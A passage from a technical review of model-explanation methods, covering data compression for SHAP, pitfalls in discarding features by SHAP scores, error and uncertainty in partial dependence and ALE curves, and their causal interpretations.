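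Testing every possible sample would take far too long. Kernel thinning, which Dwivedi and Mackey introduced in 2021, finds a good one in four steps:

1. Go through the data in pairs and send one point of each pair to each of two halves. Choose partly at random, but favour the choice that keeps the halves similar.
2. Split the halves again in the same way until the sets are small enough.
3. Keep the set with the lowest MMD from the full data.
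4. Replace its points one by one with other data points wherever this lowers the MMD further.

Baniecki and colleagues use a fast version called Compress++, which reduces n points to about √n. It compresses 20,000 points to 128 in less than a second. It uses only the feature values, so it makes no calls to the model.

### How a small discrepancy limits the error

Two propositions connect the MMD to the error of an explanation. The first concerns background data. Let $v(K)$ be the average prediction when only the features in the set K are known, and let $\tilde v(K)$ be the same average with the compressed background. If the model's predictions never exceed $C_f$ in absolute value, then

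$$|v(K)-\tilde v(K)|\le C_f\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The second concerns the explained points. If G is the global explanation from all the data, $\tilde G$ the one from the compressed data, and no local explanation is longer than $C_g$ as a vector, then

$$\|G-\tilde G\|\le C_g\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The proofs use smoothed versions of the two distributions, with densities q and $\tilde q$, and take the MMD to be the distance between those densities. Writing g(x) for the local explanation at x, the difference between the two global explanations is the integral of g(x) times q(x) − $\tilde q$(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the explanation from the sampling error:

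$$\|G-\tilde G\|^2\le\int\|g(x)\|^2dx\;\cdot\int\big(q(x)-\tilde q(x)\big)^2dx.$$

The second integral is the squared MMD. Baniecki and colleagues replace the first integral with $C_g^2$, which is valid only if the feature space has a volume of at most 1. If two features each range from 0 to 10, the volume is 100 and the bound has to be ten times larger. The propositions explain why a low MMD should help, but an analyst can't use them to put a precise error bar on a curve.

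### How much compression gains

The experiments are more persuasive than the bounds. Baniecki and colleagues computed explanations from all the validation data, then from compressed samples and random samples of the same size, repeating the sampling 33 times. With neural networks on five datasets, the average error of SHAP values and SAGE importance scores was 20 to 45 per cent lower for compressed samples than for random ones, and it varied about half as much between repetitions.

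For a gradient-based attribution method, the error fell by 35 per cent on handwritten digits, 40 per cent on pictures of clothing and 21 per cent on small colour photographs. In a further test with boosted trees, compression also made PD estimates more accurate on all 30 datasets. Overall, random samples often needed two to three times as many points, and therefore model calls, to reach the same accuracy. Using cluster centres as the sample generally led to larger errors than kernel thinning.

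These errors measure the distance from the explanation based on all the data, so compression can't correct a biased dataset or a badly fitted model. Compression also keeps rare groups rare, so if a group makes up 2 per cent of the data, a compressed set of 128 points would contain only two or three of its members. The effect-curve experiments used PD. ALE would probably need larger samples, because 128 points spread over 40 intervals leave about three in each.

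Hwang and colleagues tested compression independently, with four datasets, five types of model and 100 background points. They repeated each SHAP explanation with five random seeds. Compression could reduce the differences in the size of the SHAP values, but the ranking of the features changed about as much as with random samples. K-means clustering gave more consistent results between runs, but these could differ sharply from the explanation based on the full training data, so consistency alone does not show that a sample is good.

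Their test covers explanations of single predictions. Averaging over many points should cancel some of the instability, but not the error from a background sample that all the explanations share. Compression is still worth using because it adds almost no computation, but rankings with close scores need repeated runs.

### Are the observed points enough?

Even explaining every available data point can fail to show fully how a model uses its features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that a global explanation fitted to a few observed points may miss interactions that only appear across a larger part of the input space. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature's SHAP value can be zero at every point in the data even though the model's predictions for those points depend on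 it.

Their example has data on a ring in two dimensions. They used linear programming to choose the model's values inside and outside the ring so that the SHAP value of the first feature is zero everywhere on the ring. A smaller example works the same way. Its four data points are (0,0), (1,0) and two copies of (2,1). The table shows the model's prediction for every combination of the two features, with observed combinations in bold.

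| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | **−1** | **1** | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −3 | **0** |

The average prediction for the data is 0. At the point (0,0), the SHAP value of x₁ averages two changes:

- If x₁ becomes known first, x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected prediction is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. This is a change of +1.
- If x₂ is already known to be 0, the expected prediction is 0. Learning x₁ changes it to −1, which is a change of −1.

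The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0. The same happens with opposite signs at (1,0), and both changes are 0 at (2,1). The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ over the data is therefore 0.

Yet the first two points differ only in x₁, and their predictions are −1 and 1. SHAP attributes this whole difference to x₂, which is 0 at both points. An analyst who dropped x₁ because of its score would lose all variation in the predictions, since the best replacement using only x₂ is the constant 0.

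The problem comes from the values 3 and −3, which the model returns for combinations that never occur. They also distort PD. The PD curve for x₁ falls from 1 to −1 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, while the prediction for the observed points rises from −1 to 1.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by explaining more points. Their extended distribution treats the features as independent, so it contains every combination of the features' observed values. In the example, the SHAP value of x₁ is 2 at (0,1) and −2 at (1,1). Its average absolute value over the extended distribution is 0.5, so x₁ no longer looks irrelevant.

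They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this extended set if and only if the model doesn't use the feature anywhere in it. With two features, the argument is short. Write $v_0$ for the average prediction, $v_1(x_1)$ for the average when only x₁ is known and $v_2(x_2)$ for the average when only x₂ is known. If the SHAP value of x₁ is zero, then

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v_2(x_2)+v_0-v_1(x_1).$$

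Averaging both sides over x₂ turns the left side into $v_1(x_1)$ and the right side into a constant minus $v_1(x_1)$. So $v_1(x_1)$ must be constant, and f depends only on x₂. The averaging combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂, so the equation has to hold for unobserved combinations too. Zeros at the observed points alone therefore don't prove that f depends only on x₂.

In practice, scores are rarely exactly zero. For a model with d features and predictions between 0 and 1, suppose the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function g that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

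$$\mathbb{E}^{*}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]<d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the star means that the average runs over the extended distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, with an extra term for its sampling error.

To make this change, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, then uses the shuffled table both as the background data and as the set of points to explain. The SHAP software works without modification.

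The guarantee is weak for models with many features, though. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if d²ε is below 0.25. With 10 features, ε has to be below 0.0025, and with 30 features below 0.0003.

The bound also holds only for the shuffled data. In the earlier case of 200 points, real observations make up only 0.5 per cent of the combinations, so an average squared error of 0.005 over the shuffled data could mean an error of 1 at every real point. A score of exactly zero doesn't have this problem, because the feature then has no effect on predictions at the real points either.

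Shuffling also brings back the unrealistic combinations that make PD unreliable. If a model ignored a feature for all real inputs but reacted to it for five-room apartments of 20 square metres, the feature would get a high score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature matters for real data, though a low score is evidence that it is safe to drop. When deciding what to discard, overrating a feature is the better mistake, since keeping an unnecessary one usually does less harm than losing a necessary one.

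It isn't clear how often the original problem occurs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their examples and didn't measure how often trained models behave this way. They also say better methods exist for eliminating features. An analyst who can retrain the model can test the decision directly with dropped-feature importance. Shuffling is more useful to someone who can only query the model, or who already ranks features by mean absolute SHAP values and wants to check the lowest-ranked ones.

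## How large is the error in an estimated effect curve?

The compression experiments treated the curve from all the data as correct, but that curve is an estimate. A new dataset of the same size would give a different model and a different curve, and even the average of many such curves could be wrong.

The error in an estimated effect curve is its difference from the PD or ALE curve of f*, the true function that the model f approximates. Heiß and colleagues split the average squared error of a curve into parts that come from the model and parts that come from computing the curve on limited data. Someone can ignore the parts that come from the model only if they want to describe one fixed model rather than learn about the world.

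### Four sources of error

Let D be the data points used to compute the curve. At the feature value v, the average squared error of PD is

$$\big(\text{model bias}+\text{estimation bias}\big)^2+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v)\big]}_{\text{model variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\,\mathrm{Var}_D\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v)\big]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

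Suppose the true height is 10, and two equally likely training sets give models whose exact PD heights are 11 and 13. Computing the curve from a sample then shifts each height up or down by 0.5. The four possible estimates are 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5, and their average squared error is 5.25. The model bias is 2, which contributes 4 when squared. The model variance contributes 1 and the estimation variance contributes 0.25. There is no estimation bias, because each model's estimates average to its exact height.

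Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training sets. For PD, it is the model's own bias averaged over the marginal distribution. For ALE, it comes from the prediction differences. If $\Delta_k f$ is the change in f across interval k, the model bias is the limit, for ever narrower intervals, of

$$\sum_{k\le k(v)}\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}\mid X_s\in I_k}\Big[\mathbb{E}_f[\Delta_k f]-\Delta_k f^*\Big].$$

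A model that predicts 5 too much everywhere therefore has an unbiased ALE curve.

Estimation bias is the average gap between a model's estimated curve and its exact one:

$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\mathbb{E}_D\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v)\big]-\mathrm{PD}_f(v)\Big].$$

The estimation bias of PD is zero on held-out data, but it may be nonzero on training data because the model depends on those points. For ALE, intervals of finite width and intervals without data are two further sources of estimation bias.

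Model variance measures how much the exact curve changes from one training set to the next. For PD, it is at most the average variance of the individual predictions:

$$\mathrm{Var}_f\big[\mathrm{PD}_f(v)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}}\mathrm{Var}_f\big[f(v,X_{\bar s})\big].$$

A partial dependence curve usually varies less than single predictions do, because some of their errors cancel. For ALE, the variance of the curve at a feature value v is at most the sum of the variances of the prediction differences in all intervals up to v, multiplied by the number of those intervals.

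### Why ALE needs more points

Estimation variance comes from the sample of explained points. For PD it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_f\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f(v,X_{\bar s})\big],$$

because the curve is an average of n predictions. In the four-point example with the product model, the predictions at x₁ = 4 are 4, 8, 12 and 16, with a variance of 20. A random sample of n points from this population gives an estimation variance of 20/n, so the typical error is 1 with 20 points and 0.1 with 2,000.

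Centring each ICE curve on its own mean reduces the variance to about 2.8/n. Without interactions, the centred curves coincide, so a single data point gives the exact shape.

For ALE, each interval has its own average, based only on the points inside it. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of the differences in interval k, and no empty intervals, the estimation variance is

$$\sum_{k\le k(v)}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}\right]\approx\frac{K}{n}\sum_{k\le k(v)}\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big].$$

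With 1,000 points and 40 intervals, each average uses only 25 points. The variance is zero without interactions, because every point in an interval gives the same difference.

Doubling the number of intervals doubles the factor K/n, but the effect on the variance also depends on the model. In a smooth model, halving the width of an interval also halves the differences, which cuts $\sigma_k^2$ to a quarter. There are twice as many intervals with half as many points each, so the total variance stays about the same. In a tree model, a jump is just as large in a narrow interval as in a wide one, but fewer points are available to average it, so using many intervals is riskier.

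Heiß and colleagues tested how sample size affects the error by applying PD and ALE estimators to known functions, with 10 to 1,000,000 data points. For a feature with an interaction, PD's error fell roughly as 1/n. ALE's error was closer to K/n in small samples, where K is the number of intervals, and to 1/n in large ones. For a feature without interactions, PD's error was negligible at every sample size, while ALE's dropped sharply once there were as many data points as intervals.

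### Simulations with fitted models

The main simulations use three true functions, each with two additional irrelevant features:

- $x_1+x_2^2/2+x_1x_2$, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂.
- $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-\tfrac12)^2+10x_4+5x_5$, a standard benchmark by Friedman with independent features.
- The combined amplitude of two interfering waves, a physics formula that depends on each wave's amplitude and phase, also with independent features.

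Heiß and colleagues added noise to the responses and drew samples of 1,250 or 10,000 points. They fitted additive models, which here included smooth surfaces for pairs of features, and boosted trees from the XGBoost library. Each model had a tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. They computed the curves in three ways:

- Training data: fit the model to all n points and use the same points for the curve.
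- Validation data: fit the model to 80 per cent of the points and use the other 20 per cent for the curve.
- Cross-validation: divide the data into five parts, fit five models that each leave out one part, compute each model's curve on the part it left out, and average the five curves.

The table shows the mean squared error of the centred curves for x₁, averaged over 30 repetitions, in the correlated setting with 1,250 points and tuned models.

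| Model | Curve | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive with pairs | PD | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Additive with pairs | ALE | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| XGBoost | PD | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| XGBoost | ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The true PD curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1, so an error of 0.301 means XGBoost's curve is typically off by about 0.55. That is substantial for a line that rises by 4 between x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. Bias accounts for 96 per cent of this error. The likely cause is extrapolation, since the trees have almost no data where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. The additive model has the same form as the true function and extrapolates well.

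More data reduced the error by a much larger proportion for ALE than for PD. With 10,000 points, XGBoost's error on validation data fell from 0.047 to 0.005 for ALE and from 0.301 to 0.180 for PD. The comparison somewhat favors ALE, however, because the true and estimated curves used the same intervals, so the errors don't include the effect of interval width.

Tuning a model for accurate predictions doesn't necessarily give it the most accurate PD curves. With 10,000 points, the PD error for x₁ was 0.10 for the overfitted XGBoost model and 0.18 for the tuned one. For x₂, the tuned model had the lower error, 0.12 against 0.27.

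### Training data or held-out data?

Some practitioners avoid computing effect curves on training data because the model may have overfitted it, while others prefer training data because the sample is larger. Held-out data matter for permutation importance because a model's error on its training data usually underestimates its error on new data. This reason doesn't apply directly to PD and ALE, which don't use the responses.

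In the simulations, estimating PD on training data caused no noticeable extra bias, even for overfitted models. When the sample was small, ALE was often less biased on training data than on validation data. With 250 validation points and a grid of 100 values, each interval has only two or three points, so part of ALE's disadvantage on validation data comes from using too many intervals for the sample size.

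The sources of variance also differed between PD and ALE. In the Friedman setting with 1,250 points, an overfitted XGBoost model and training data, estimation contributed only 0.003 of the total variance of 0.086 in the PD curve for x₁. For ALE on validation data, estimation contributed 0.074 of 0.094, even with the tuned model. These splits are rough, because the estimation variance for ALE sometimes exceeded the total.

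Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models, because averaging five fits cancels some of their differences. It lowered the total variance of that PD curve from 0.086 to 0.046. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe to use and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative if the model may be overfitted. They tested only two types of model and few features. Another limitation for an auditor is that a cross-validated curve averages five models, none of which is the one in use.

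### Uncertainty bands from refitted models

Molnar, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Relating PDP and PFI to the Data Generating Process*, propose the learner-PD, which averages PD curves from several refitted models. The spread of these curves gives an uncertainty band. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, give the variance estimate for k refits as

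$$\left(\frac1k+c\right)\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\Big(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_d(v)-\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(v)\Big)^2,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_d$ is the curve from refit d and $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}$ is the average curve. The band extends from the average by the square root of this variance times a quantile of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

If every refit used new data, c would be zero. Analysts usually draw overlapping samples from one dataset, so the curves vary less than curves fitted to independent samples would. The correction sets c to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. Suppose 15 refits each train on 80 per cent of the data and test on the rest, so c is 0.25, and the curves' heights at v have a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent band is ±1.1 without the correction and ±2.4 with it.

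The correction relies on strong assumptions that often fail, but it helps. In simulations with 1,000 data points, Golchian and Wright found that uncorrected bands generally contained their target much less often than the intended 95 per cent. When data were missing, filling each gap once made the bands too narrow because it treated guesses as observations. Filling the gaps several times in different ways and pooling the results usually brought the rate much closer to 95 per cent.

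The target in these tests was the average curve that the learning algorithm would produce, not the curve of the true function, so the bands leave out model bias. In the simulation with correlated features by Heiß and colleagues, the tuned XGBoost model's PD curves for x₁ had a standard deviation of 0.11 between repetitions but a bias of 0.54. A band computed from refits of that model could be narrow and still miss the true curve almost everywhere.

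### Bootstrapped ALE and single-model bands

*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) compares two ways of making bands for ALE. Both use the bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the original size by sampling rows with replacement. Data-only bootstrapping keeps the fitted model and recomputes the curve on each new dataset. Model bootstrapping refits the model on each new dataset before recomputing the curve. Both methods keep the interval edges from the full data because the analyst couldn't combine curves with different intervals.

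Okoli demonstrates the difference with an additive model of average mathematics scores from 160 schools. Over 100 bootstrap samples, refitting the model generally gave much wider bands than bootstrapping only the data. Okoli recommends refitting for small datasets (usually fewer than 2,000 rows) and accepts data-only bands for larger ones if the analyst has properly validated the model.

That advice is too lenient if the question is about the world. A band from a single fitted model includes only estimation variance and leaves out model variance and model bias. For the overfitted XGBoost model in the Friedman setting, such a band for PD would be more than five times too narrow, even before counting bias. For ALE on the same training data, it would be only about 24 per cent too narrow, because estimation causes more of ALE's variance. With an additive model, a single-model band for a centred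 PD curve has zero width, however poor the model is. Single-model bands are suitable for describing one fixed model.

Software rarely makes this distinction clear. Of the nine ALE packages in Okoli's survey, five drew no intervals, and only Okoli's own package could refit the model.

Okoli also compares each curve with the effects of random features. A grey band on the plot contains the entire ALE curve for 95 per cent of such features. An effect counts as significant only where its bootstrap band lies completely outside the grey band. In the school data, the effect of socioeconomic status was significant at very low and very high values, but the effect of whether a school was public or Catholic was not significant.

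The average size of the effect was 0.38 points for school type and 0.36 for a column of random numbers. Okoli picked that column because it showed interesting patterns, so it may not be typical. Still, its average effect had a p-value of 0.000 to three decimal places, which is a good reason to look at the bands as well as the p-values.

### How far can a curve move?

Baniecki and colleagues derive limits on how far an effect curve can move when the data or the model changes, whether or not the change is deliberate. Uncertainty bands, by contrast, describe ordinary random variation.

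Suppose first that the model stays the same and the data distribution changes from p to p′. Let B be the largest absolute prediction. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. For PD,

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_{p}(v)-\mathrm{PD}_{p'}(v)\big|\le 2B\cdot d_{TV}\big(p_{X_{\bar s}},p'_{X_{\bar s}}\big).$$

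M plots have the same limit, with the conditional distributions at v in place of the marginal ones.

In the earlier example of a model that predicts 1 when two features have the same sign, widening the second feature's range from (−1, 1) to (−1, 3) raised the curve from 0.5 to 0.75. The total variation distance is 0.5 and B is 1, so the limit is 1, four times the actual change. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction shifts both curves equally and halves B, so the limit falls to 0.5.

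For ALE, the limit depends on the steepest slope of the model, L:

$$\big|\mathrm{ALE}_{p}(v)-\mathrm{ALE}_{p'}(v)\big|\le 2L\,(v-z_0)\,\max_z d_{TV}\big(p_{X_{\bar s}\mid X_s=z},\,p'_{X_{\bar s}\mid X_s=z}\big).$$

This limit applies to the curve before centring. It grows from left to right because errors accumulate along the curve. It gives no guarantee for trees, because their predictions jump and a jump has no finite slope.

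If the data stay the same and the model changes from f to f′, the limits are

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_f(v)-\mathrm{PD}_{f'}(v)\big|\le\max_x\big|f(x)-f'(x)\big|,$$

$$\big|\mathrm{ALE}_f(v)-\mathrm{ALE}_{f'}(v)\big|\le(v-z_0)\,\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(x)-\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x_s}(x)\right|.$$

The maximum for PD is taken over all inputs, including impossible ones, while the one for ALE is taken only over the data's domain $\mathcal X$. The product x₁ × x₂ and the polynomial 3x₁² − 5x₁x₂ + 3x₂² agree on the diagonal. Among the combinations that PD uses, they differ by up to 27, and their PD curves for x₁ differ by 10.5 at x₁ = 1. The two functions also have the same slopes on the diagonal, so the limit for ALE is zero if the data fill the diagonal.

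All of these limits describe the worst case. To measure how much the curves change in practice, Baniecki and colleagues first altered the data used to explain trained neural networks, either by adding random noise or by using a search algorithm designed to distort the curve. The search could usually change the curves drastically on data about diabetes patients, but large changes were often hard to achieve on a synthetic dataset. PD was more robust than M plots on average, but this experiment didn't include ALE.

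Baniecki and colleagues then added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another, on six datasets. In many cases, the ALE curves changed much less than the PD and M plots did. They count this as failing a basic check, because a description of a model should change when the model changes drastically. The experiment had no true curves for comparison, so it can't show which method described the altered networks more accurately.

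### Importance scores based on ALE

Errors in the curves carry over to importance scores computed from them. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) defines a feature's main importance as the variance of its ALE curve over the data. This measure misses opposite effects that cancel, so the paper also defines a total importance that includes interactions.

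The total importance is the variance across many separate curves, each made by joining individual prediction differences from neighbouring intervals instead of averaging the differences within each interval. One version joins differences of the same rank, such as the smallest in every interval. Another joins differences from data points with similar values of the other features, which makes the score less sensitive to noise in the model. The total is never smaller than the main importance, and the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions. In the switch model from earlier, where x₁ has a slope of +1 or −1, the main importance of x₁ is 0 and the total is ⅓.

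Zhu and Apley tested the scores on the earlier simulation, with x₁ + x₂² and 200 points along a line, using 100 newly trained neural networks. The table shows the square roots of the scores, with standard deviations across repetitions in brackets. Permutation scores are on a different scale, so only their spread relative to the mean is comparable.

| Feature | ALE, main | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
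| x₁ | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.474 (0.130) |
| x₂ | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.513 (0.187) |

The correct values on the ALE and SHAP scale are about 0.29 and 0.30, so both methods were nearly right on average. But an analyst normally has only one model. In the most extreme repetition, SHAP gave x₁ a score of 0.689 and x₂ only 0.005, although the two features are almost equally important. The most extreme ALE scores were 0.202 and 0.379, which is still a large error.

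## Which curve answers which question about the model or the world?

Every error in the previous section is a distance from a target, and PD and ALE curves have different targets. Three questions about the surface of an apartment show how far apart such targets can be:

- What price does the model return for five rooms in 25 square metres? This question is about the function f, and any input will do, including one that never occurs.
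- How do the model's prices change with surface among apartments like those in the data? This is about f on realistic inputs only.
- What would an apartment sell for if its owner built an extension? This is about the world, where an extension may also add a room and where f may be wrong.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate questions about the model from questions about the world by distinguishing ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if some function of the other features gives the same predictions as f for every possible input. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values in the world would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses but not the other, and both differ from statistical irrelevance. For example, ethnicity is functionally irrelevant to a lender's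 model that never receives it, but the model's predictions may still differ between ethnic groups because they depend on postcodes. The model would then violate demographic parity, a fairness rule that requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who work on SHAP values disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional distribution. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal version with a small example. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. At the point (1,1), the prediction is ½ above the average. With marginal averaging, x₁ gets all of the ½ and x₂ gets nothing. With conditional averaging, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so x₂ gets ½ if it is revealed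 first and 0 if it is revealed second. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼, even though the model ignores x₂.

Their general argument distinguishes a property of the apartment from the number entered into the model. Changing the surface in the input doesn't change the number of rooms in the input, even if the two are strongly correlated in the city. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is the marginal average, which is the PD formula. This reasoning requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because the inputs cause the model's output by construction.

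Others object that this average includes the model's output in regions where there are no data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) ascribes this view to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind and warned that highly correlated features can receive implausibly large attributions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the application. They illustrate the effect of conditional averaging with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, whose features all have mean zero, explained at the point (1,1,1). The marginal SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values work out to 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the two correlated features share their credit almost equally.

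They argue for being true to the model with the example of a bank that explains its decisions to loan applicants. They fitted a logistic regression to loan data, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that comes from setting the feature to its average. The example still has a practical point, which is that changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change the decision.

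The opposite case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP values, because the conditional values also assigned importance to the dropped genes. Marginal values also recovered more of the 40 when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A scientist who wants to be true to the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

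Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model never received. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it received credit because it correlates with the inputs. This could help an auditor look for proxies of a protected characteristic, as long as nobody takes the credit as evidence that the model uses the feature.

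Effect curves divide similarly, with PD true to the model and the M plot true to the data. ALE combines the two by measuring changes in the model's predictions and averaging them where the data lie.

### Two exact curves that disagree

Not every gap between a PD and an ALE curve comes from extrapolation. One example is the model f = x₁ × x₂. Let both features be standard normal with correlation r. The formula for f is known everywhere, so there is no fitting error, and we can compute both curves exactly.

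For PD, x₂ keeps its marginal distribution, which has mean zero:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=v\cdot\mathbb{E}[X_2]=0.$$

For ALE, the slope of f in the direction of x₁ is x₂, and among points with x₁ = z the average of x₂ is rz. Integrating this and subtracting the mean gives

$$\mathrm{ALE}(v)=\int_{z_0}^{v} r z\,dz-c=\frac{r\,(v^2-1)}{2}.$$

An early version of Apley's paper omits the division by two from this result, an error that the revised version with Zhu corrects. Without the division, the result is r(v² − 1), which is the centred M plot instead. The average prediction at x₁ = v is rv², which includes the contributions of both features.

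With r = 0.8, the three curves give three different answers for a move from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2:

| Curve | Change from 0 to 2 | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | Setting x₁ to 2 instead of 0 in every row leaves the average prediction unchanged |
| ALE | +1.6 | The sum of small steps, each averaged over points that are already at that value of x₁ |
| M plot | +3.2 | Points with x₁ = 2 have predictions 3.2 higher, on average, than points with x₁ = 0 |

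The PD curve is flat because the rising and falling ICE curves cancel. The ALE curve is U-shaped because x₂ is mostly positive where x₁ is high and mostly negative where x₁ is low. A small increase in x₁ therefore tends to raise predictions on the right of the plot and lower them on the left.

PD and ALE are equally correct but answer different questions. PD is the curve to use for a plan to give every case the same value of x₁, while the slope of ALE near x₁ = 2, which is 1.6 per unit, is the better guide for a plan to raise x₁ slightly for cases now near 2. A question about one particular case needs that case's ICE curve rather than PD or ALE. For a point at (2, 1.6), the ICE curve shows that the prediction would fall from 3.2 to 0 if x₁ fell to 0.

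### When partial dependence shows a causal effect

So far the questions have been about f. For the third question, Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence. PD has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to estimate causal effects from observational data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_s=v)\big]=\int \mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X_s=v,\,X_{\bar s}=x_{\bar s}\big]\,dP(x_{\bar s}).$$

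The left side is the average outcome Y if someone stepped in and set the feature to v for everyone. If the model f equals the expected outcome given all the features, the right side is PD. The formula is valid under two conditions:

1. The feature under study doesn't influence any of the other features.
2. The other features block every back-door path, meaning every non-causal route between the feature and the outcome that starts with a cause of the feature.

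A common cause of a feature and the outcome creates a backdoor path between them. If central districts have smaller apartments and higher prices, surface and price are associated through the district even when surface has no effect on price. Including the district in the model blocks this path.

Adding more features doesn't always help. Suppose a feature has two causes, one that also influences the feature under study and another that also influences the outcome. Holding that feature fixed creates a statistical link between its two causes, and so a noncausal association between the feature under study and the outcome. An analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the subject, rather than predictive accuracy, to decide which features belong in the model.

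Zhao and Hastie apply this to 39,797 online news articles. Editors usually choose the title near the end of the process, so the other features can affect that choice but are unlikely to be affected by it. In the raw data, articles with emotionally extreme titles get up to 30 per cent more shares. The PD curve shows an effect of at most 10 per cent. If the 58 features in the data cover all the common causes of title choice and shares, most of the raw difference would come from other properties of those articles.

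Zhao and Hastie are more cautious in interpreting the relationship between air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. PD curves from three kinds of model stay roughly level and then drop at a high concentration of nitrogen oxides. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unmeasured common cause. They regard PD plots as a source of hypotheses, not a replacement for a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. The agreement between the models is little evidence that the drop is causal, because a common cause missing from the data would distort all three curves in the same way.

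### How a mediator changes the answer

A mediator is a feature through which another feature has part of its effect. Crime may be one in the Boston data. Houses further from the employment centres cost more on average, but the ICE curves for distance fall, mostly at very short distances, so the model predicts lower prices further out when everything else stays the same. Zhao and Hastie suggest that crime may be one reason for this difference, since it tends to be higher near the centre and lowers prices.

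Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a house's price in thousands is 500 − 10 × distance − 20 × crime, and crime at a given distance averages 12 − distance. Moving a house 4 kilometres further out has a direct effect of −40. It also lowers crime by 4, which adds 80 to the price, so the total effect is +40.

| Curve for distance | Change over 4 kilometres |
|---|---|
| PD or ALE, with crime in the model | −40 |
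| M plot, with crime in the model | +40 |
| PD, with crime left out of the model | +40 |

The PD curve in the first row does not meet the first condition, because distance influences crime. It holds crime fixed while distance changes, so it shows only the direct effect. A planner who mistook it for the total effect would get that effect's sign wrong.

Although the M plot is a biased description of f, it gives the correct total effect here because it lets crime change with distance, as would happen in the world in this example. This works only because nothing in the example influences distance. Zhao and Hastie make the same assumption about location in Boston and use the raw relationship between distance and price to judge the total effect. With a common cause, as in the district example, the M plot would be wrong.

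### The direction of the arrow

ALE also has a causal interpretation. In the talk *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, Zhao (2024) shows that for a feature with values 0 and 1, ALE matches the formula for a natural direct effect. This is the effect of changing the feature while its mediators stay at the levels they would have had without the change. For a continuous feature, ALE accumulates many small effects of this kind.

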